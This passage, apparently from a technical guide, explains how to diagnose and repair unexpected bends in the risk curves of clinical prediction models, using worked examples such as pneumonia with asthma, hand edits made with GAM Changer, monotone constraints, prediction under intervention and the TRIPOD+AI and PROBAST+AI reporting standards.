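| Chance | The bend disappears in new patients | It reappears in new patients, with many deaths beyond the turn | Another model fitted to the same patients shows it |
| Data artefact | It disappears without the suspect rows, but not without as many random rows | It remains at hospitals that measure and code the value differently | The model is accurate on test data with the same coding |
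| Treatment | The turn moves with the level at which hospitals start treatment | Risk keeps falling where the treatment rate is flat | Sicker patients get more treatment |
| Selection | It appears among patients but not in the whole population | It is equally strong in the whole population | It remains after adjustment for the recorded risk factors |
| Reverse causation | It shrinks when the model uses values from before the illness | Values from many years earlier give the same bend | It remains without the deaths in the first year |
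| Hidden group or shortcut | It disappears within each hospital or patient group | It remains within every group, and changing the suspected cue has no effect | The model performs well at a new hospital |
| Real physiology | Moving patients across the turn in a trial changes their risk as the curve predicts | A large trial that moves patients well across the turn finds no such change | There is a plausible mechanism, or a trial whose groups barely differed found no effect |

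## Repairing, constraining or restricting the model

Once an analyst has found a likely cause for a bend, the right response depends on how people will use the prediction. The asthma effect, for example, can stay in an insurer's forecasting model but not in a hospital's admissions tool. As van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) explain in *The risks of risk assessment*, the risk predicted under current care does not show whether more treatment would help a high-risk patient or whether less would be safe for a low-risk one.

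One example is QRISK3, which UK doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored statins that people started during follow-up. Someone can therefore appear at low risk partly because similar people began treatment later.

| Likely cause of the bend | To forecast outcomes under current care | To decide whom to treat |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Smooth the curve or merge bins | The same |
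| Data artefact | Correct the data and refit | The same |
| Treatment | Leave the curve | Model the treatment, or edit the curve as a stopgap |
| Selection or reverse causation | Leave the curve, but use it only for the same kind of patients | Find earlier measurements or a wider population |
| Hidden group or shortcut | Add the group as an input, or remove the cue | The same |
| Real physiology | Leave the curve | Leave the curve |

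### Correcting the data or dropping the input

Correcting the data is the best repair for an artefact, and it was the only one that could work for the imputed P/F ratios. It fails if nobody kept the original values or if the hospital's live system still prepares data the old way. For example, refitting a model with missing ratios coded as -1 does not help if the live system still replaces them with the mean.

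In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana advises keeping suspicious inputs in the model, letting it become as biased as it can, and then editing what it learned. Dropping those inputs looks simpler, but the bias then moves to other inputs, where it is harder to see.

Suppose 10% of patients have asthma, and 70% of them use an inhaler, compared with 5% of everyone else. About 61% of inhaler users then have asthma, but only 3% of non-users do. If the analyst drops asthma from the model, inhaler use takes over much of its effect:

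-0.22 × (0.61 - 0.03) = -0.13 in log-odds, approximately

Inhalers now look protective, even if they had no effect in the original model. Dropping an input makes more sense when it carries little medical information, such as a hospital code, or when doctors won't have it at prediction time.

### Editing a curve by hand

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a free tool for editing additive models in a web browser. An analyst can change the scores in one range of a curve without affecting any other curve.

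The user loads a trained model and a sample of patients, then selects part of a curve. The tool can join two points with a straight line, set the selected range to the level at one edge, force the curve to rise or fall there, or delete the input's effect. It immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those in the selected range and for any chosen group, such as women. It also shows which other characteristics are unusually common among the affected patients. The tool logs every edit with a note of the reason, and the user can go back to any earlier version.

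The team worked with a doctor to edit the pneumonia model using the tool. They raised the predicted risk for patients over 100 to the level of slightly younger ones, which affected 28 of the 5,000 patients they had loaded. Accuracy fell by 0.0004 because the model now classed two survivors as deaths. The affected patients were disproportionately women. The team also replaced the jump at age 86 with a steady rise from 81 to 87, and deleted the asthma effect.

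A second edited model was trained on records of 26,564 children to help doctors decide who needs treatment for sepsis. Its predicted risk peaked at a body temperature of about 96°F (35.6°C), although a colder child should be in at least as much danger, so the doctor editing the model drew a straight line across the peak. Predicted risk also fell when systolic blood pressure was more than 15 mmHg below normal for the child's age. The doctor raised the risk for these readings to its level at 15 mmHg below normal. Many of the lowest readings were probably errors, but the doctor preferred false alarms to missed cases of sepsis.

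That model's outcome was whether a child had received sepsis treatment, so its curves partly reflect doctors' past decisions, and smoothing the temperature curve does not change that.

The results of hand editing depend heavily on who does it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model of loan repayment, in which people with almost no debt had unexpectedly low scores. Five thought the pattern made sense, but two of those five removed it anyway, for different reasons. One participant worried that anyone could use the tool to add whatever relationship they wanted. The log helps because a reviewer can see and challenge each change.

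An edit can also be too small. Deleting the asthma effect gives patients with asthma an average risk. In the invented example where 20% of them would die at home, the edited model would still predict only about 10%. Wang and colleagues call the edit conservative for a similar reason, and say further work is needed to show whether the risk should be higher. Deleting one curve also leaves in place any part of the effect that other inputs carry. If an EBM had two exact copies of an input, deleting the curve for one would remove only about half of the effect.

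### Searching among equally accurate models

An analyst can also look for another model that predicts about as well and already has an acceptable curve, instead of editing the first one. There are usually many. Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, search all the GAMs whose loss (prediction error plus a penalty for complexity) is within a chosen margin of the best model's.

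With the bins fixed, a GAM is just a list of scores, w. The good models form a region around the best one, and the researchers approximate that region with an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval:

(w - c)ᵀ Q (w - c) ≤ 1

Here c is the centre, and the matrix Q describes how quickly the fit gets worse in each direction. Scores for bins with few patients can change a lot before the model leaves the region. To find a model with a rising curve, the program minimises the left side while requiring each score on that curve to be at least as high as the one before. If the result is no more than 1, the region contains such a model. The search took 0.04 seconds in one example. An analyst can also draw the desired curve and ask for the closest one in the region.

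The team tried this on 24,508 patients from MIMIC-II, where the best model's P/F curve dipped suddenly at a ratio of about 330. They drew 10,000 models at random from the region. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, but in some of the others the curve jumped up at that point. They also found a model in which risk only fell as the P/F ratio increased and only rose as bilirubin increased, while the other curves barely changed.

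Allowing more loss gives the analyst more curves to choose from but lowers accuracy. This table gives average AUCs for 1,000 models drawn at random at each margin:

| Extra loss allowed | AUC on test patients |
|---|---|
| None (the best model) | 0.803 |
| 0.5% | 0.803 |
| 1% | 0.802 |
| 5% | 0.794 |
| 10% | 0.784 |

A model that meets a particular request may do better or worse than these averages.

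The P/F example also shows how the search can mislead. Zhong and colleagues attribute the jump to mean imputation, but the bin where it occurs holds only about 0.012% of patients, or three people. If their file had the same 60% of imputed ratios, the patients with those ratios must be in a neighbouring bin. Fitting a smooth curve would then remove the visible warning but leave the imputed values in the data.

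### Forcing a curve to be monotone

Analysts can also build the expected direction into training. According to *Constrained Generalized Additive 2 Model with Consideration of High-Order Interactions* (Watanabe, Kuramata and colleagues, 2021), the program for boosted trees penalises any split that breaks the required direction and passes limits on to later splits. For example, if risk must rise with creatinine, a split might give low values a score of 0.1 and high values 0.3. In a common version of the method, the midpoint of 0.2 becomes a ceiling for later splits on the low side and a floor for those on the high side. As creatinine rises, the score from each tree then rises or stays flat, and so does the sum of the scores.

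Smooth curves need a different method. *On some extensions of shape-constrained generalized additive modelling in R* (Pya Arnqvist, 2024) describes building a curve from overlapping pieces, each with a coefficient. Each coefficient equals the previous one plus exp(b), which is positive for any b, so the coefficients always increase and the curve rises.

Designers can apply the same trick to a neural network by keeping every weight on the path from the input to the prediction positive. With the most common activation function, ReLU, this also prevents the curve from levelling off after a rise, so they need other functions as well. Some designers instead penalise falls in the curve at a sample of points during training, but the curve may still fall between those points.

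A constraint can improve predictions when the bends are noise. When Watanabe and colleagues made three of the nine inputs monotone in a model of Californian house prices, the typical error on new data fell from about $50,500 to $48,300. The error on the training data rose, as one would expect if the constraint stopped the model from fitting noise. But the data were not medical, and the result does not show what happens when treatment causes the bend.

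A finished curve can also be made monotonic. Caruana recommends the pool-adjacent-violators method, which averages neighbouring bins that are in the wrong order, weighted by their numbers of patients. Suppose three creatinine bins have scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the last two have 100 patients each. The method gives both of those bins a score of 0.4. This raises the predicted risk of the sickest patients but lowers that of the moderately ill, whose score of 0.5 may have been right. If treatment caused the fall from 0.5 to 0.3, raising the last bin to 0.5 is safer.

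Monotone constraints have two main dangers. One is that they flatten true valleys. Suppose 50 patients with low potassium have a 20% risk of death, 900 with normal potassium have 5%, and 50 with high potassium have 20%. If risk may only rise, the program has to pool the first two groups:

(50 × 20% + 900 × 5%) / 950 = 5.8%

Forcing predicted risk to rise with potassium across the whole range makes a patient with dangerously low potassium look almost healthy. The solution is to constrain the curve separately on each side of its lowest point, as GAM Changer allows, or to leave it unchanged.

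The other danger is that a constraint can hide a bias without removing it. If two inputs are exact copies and risk falls at high values of both, preventing the first curve from falling makes it flat, and the second curve then shows the entire fall. Every prediction stays the same, but the curve that worried the analyst now looks fine. The same can happen in part with creatinine and blood urea nitrogen, which carry overlapping information. Fitting the model without constraints first, keeping those plots, and comparing all the other curves with them after adding a constraint is therefore safer.

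### Why old test data cannot judge the repair

If treatment caused the bend, the test patients received that treatment too. For example, a group of patients with asthma might have an 8.2% risk of death, but would have a 10% risk without asthma. The original model predicts 8.2%, which matches their death rate in the test data. After the analyst deletes the asthma effect, the model predicts 10%, so the repair makes it look less accurate.

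The error is also tiny, raising the average log loss (the negative log-likelihood per patient) by about 0.002 for these patients and by less across the whole dataset. If the model's log loss is about 0.27, which is plausible for these data, a 1% margin is 0.0027. Models with and without the asthma effect would then count as equally accurate, and the old data are no help in judging which is safer.

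Repairs to data artefacts are easier to check than repairs for treatment effects. For example, an analyst can test the edited heart-rate curve at a hospital that records normal heart rates properly. The equivalent test for a treatment effect would use patients who went untreated for reasons unrelated to their health, but ordinary records rarely identify them.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment plan

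A model that will guide treatment should predict what would happen with and without the treatment, which researchers call prediction under intervention. Adding treatment as an input is not enough. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of PREDICT, a heart disease model from New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it predicts a five-year risk of 11%. If the user changes only the medication entry to "no", the risk falls to 8%. Stopping the drug would probably not help her. Doctors prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, and the model has no input for that history.

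Training only on untreated patients causes the same problem, because doctors had reasons for not treating them. Training only on treated patients does not help either. A review of models for patients on heart-lung machines found that all 58 studies included only people who had received the treatment, yet 11 aimed to help doctors decide whether to start it.

One solution is to take the treatment effect from randomised trials and fix it in the model. For a simple case, the treatment formula from earlier can run backwards:

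underlying risk = observed risk / (1 - e × p)

In the invented example with an observed risk of 18.4% at level 4, 90% of patients treated and e = 0.6, this gives the correct 40%. But if the analyst wrongly believes that treatment removes only 30% of the risk, the result is 25%. The corrected curve would still rise at every level, so the analyst could not detect the mistake from its shape.

In *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention*, Sperrin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested more complete versions on the records of 4 million people in the UK. They note that a model with a fixed treatment effect can count the benefit twice. Suppose a drug lowers log-odds by 0.25, and the model also subtracts 0.20 when blood pressure drops by 10 mmHg. At the first visit, the model predicts a benefit of 0.25. At the next visit, the patient is on the drug and their blood pressure is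 10 mmHg lower, so the model subtracts 0.45. They avoid this by continuing to use the blood pressure from before treatment.

Fixing effects at their causal values usually makes a model somewhat less accurate, because ordinary models often link blood pressure drugs to higher risk, as PREDICT did, while the drugs' causal effect is to lower it. Sperrin and colleagues therefore combine an ordinary model for the first visit with a second part that handles later changes in treatment. Its predictions differed from observed risk by about 0.1 percentage points on average, compared with 0.5 for the version that fixed the effects of all modifiable risk factors.

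These methods depend on strong assumptions:

- The trial effect must apply to the model's patients and must suit a model with these inputs.
- If the analyst estimates the effect from records instead, those records must include everything that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome.
- Any diagram of how treatments affect risk must include every important route.
- When the model predicts a treatment's effect from the change in blood pressure, two treatments that lower it equally must bring the same benefit by that route.

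The methods also need records of patients who went without treatment, which may not exist for a group such as pneumonia patients with asthma.

### When an accurate model causes harm

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and stops treating patients with a poor outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

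Here is a version with invented numbers, for 100 patients of each kind:

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow tumour, alive at six months | 60 | 60 |
| Fast tumour, alive at six months | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model appears to have improved even though twenty more people die. Conversely, if a model helps doctors identify high-risk patients and treat them effectively, more of those patients survive, and the AUC may fall as a result.

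Calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, does not solve the problem. In the table, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived, so its calibration got worse. A model that saved lives would also lose calibration, because fewer people would die than it predicted. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that remains perfectly calibrated after it starts guiding care has either not changed treatment or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no input and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one, but the examples still show that accuracy after deployment is a poor measure of benefit.

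The monitoring plans of the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency have been criticised for concentrating on predictive performance. Hospitals should also track changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes. The best test of a model's effect on patients is a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to randomly chosen doctors or hospitals and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the rest. For a repaired pneumonia model, such a trial should report deaths among patients with asthma separately.

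### Restricting what people use the model for

If no repair is convincing, developers can limit the model to uses that its curves support. Van Geloven and colleagues suggest uses such as planning care and offering patients psychological support. Developers can also set the software to give no prediction in a range with too few patients, or for a kind of patient missing from the training data.

A written warning may not be enough, and a restriction is more likely to work if the software enforces it. In a study of more than 17 million adults in England, current smokers appeared less likely to die of COVID-19 once the analysis adjusted for other factors, including lung disease that smoking can cause. The researchers warned against reading this as an effect of smoking. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policymakers still took it to mean smoking was protective, and France almost excluded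 smokers from its measures to shield vulnerable people.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, set out 27 items that a report on a prediction model should cover. Several of them bear directly on unexpected bends:

| Item | What the report should describe | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| 3b | Intended purpose and users | Which decision the model supports, and whether that decision needs the risk with or without treatment |
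| 6c | Treatments received and how the study handled them | Treatment rates along the curve, and treatments started during follow-up |
| 7 and 11 | Data preparation and missing values | Default codes, units and the share of imputed values for each input |
| 12b | How the analysis handled each input | Bins, smoothing and monotone constraints |
| 22 | The full model | Enough detail to redraw the curves before and after any repair |
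| 27a | Poor or missing data when the model is in use | What the live system does when a laboratory result is missing |

No item requires the risk curves themselves, so a reviewer should request them, along with the numbers of patients and deaths in each part of the curve. SHAP plots can help with a black-box model, but the review *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) warns against interpreting SHAP values as causal effects.

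TRIPOD+AI concerns what a study reports. To judge how well researchers did the work, reviewers can use *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), which has 16 questions about developing a model and 18 about evaluating it, covering the patients, inputs, outcome and analysis. It defines bias as a systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. By that definition, the pneumonia model's AUC could be unbiased even though the model is dangerous for deciding admissions. That problem belongs under applicability, the model's suitability for its intended use, which the tool rates separately. Van Geloven and colleagues want both TRIPOD and PROBAST to cover exactly which risk a model predicts, including the role of treatment.

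To assess performance, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends the AUC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted risks and a decision curve, which weighs correct alarms against false ones at different thresholds. If all of these are calculated from old records, they share the blind spot described above.

Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated, so a hospital may have to insist on this evidence itself. A one-page record for each important bend makes the decision easier to check later. This one is for an invented hospital model:

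| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Flag ward patients for an intensive care review |
| Bend | Risk falls from 25% at a creatinine of 4 mg/dL to 18% at 7 mg/dL, other inputs being equal |
| Data beyond the turn | 1,900 patients, 310 deaths |
| Chance | The fall reappears in the following year's patients |
| Data artefact | No default codes or mixed units found; bend present at both laboratories |
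| Treatment during the stay | Dialysis rises from 12% to 35% of patients, so it would have to remove more than 100% of the risk to explain the fall by itself |
| Hidden group | The fall disappears without long-term dialysis patients, but not without an equal number of random patients |
| Not tested | Muscle mass, because the hospital does not measure cystatin C |
| Suspected cause | A larger share of long-term dialysis patients at high creatinine |
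| Decision | Add long-term dialysis as an input and refit; do not use the model to decide when to start dialysis |
| Effect of the repair | Creatinine curve now levels off above 4 mg/dL; urea and potassium curves unchanged; AUC unchanged |
| Responsible | Names of the analyst and the kidney specialist, with the date |
| Review | After 12 months, or sooner if the dialysis policy or laboratory method changes |
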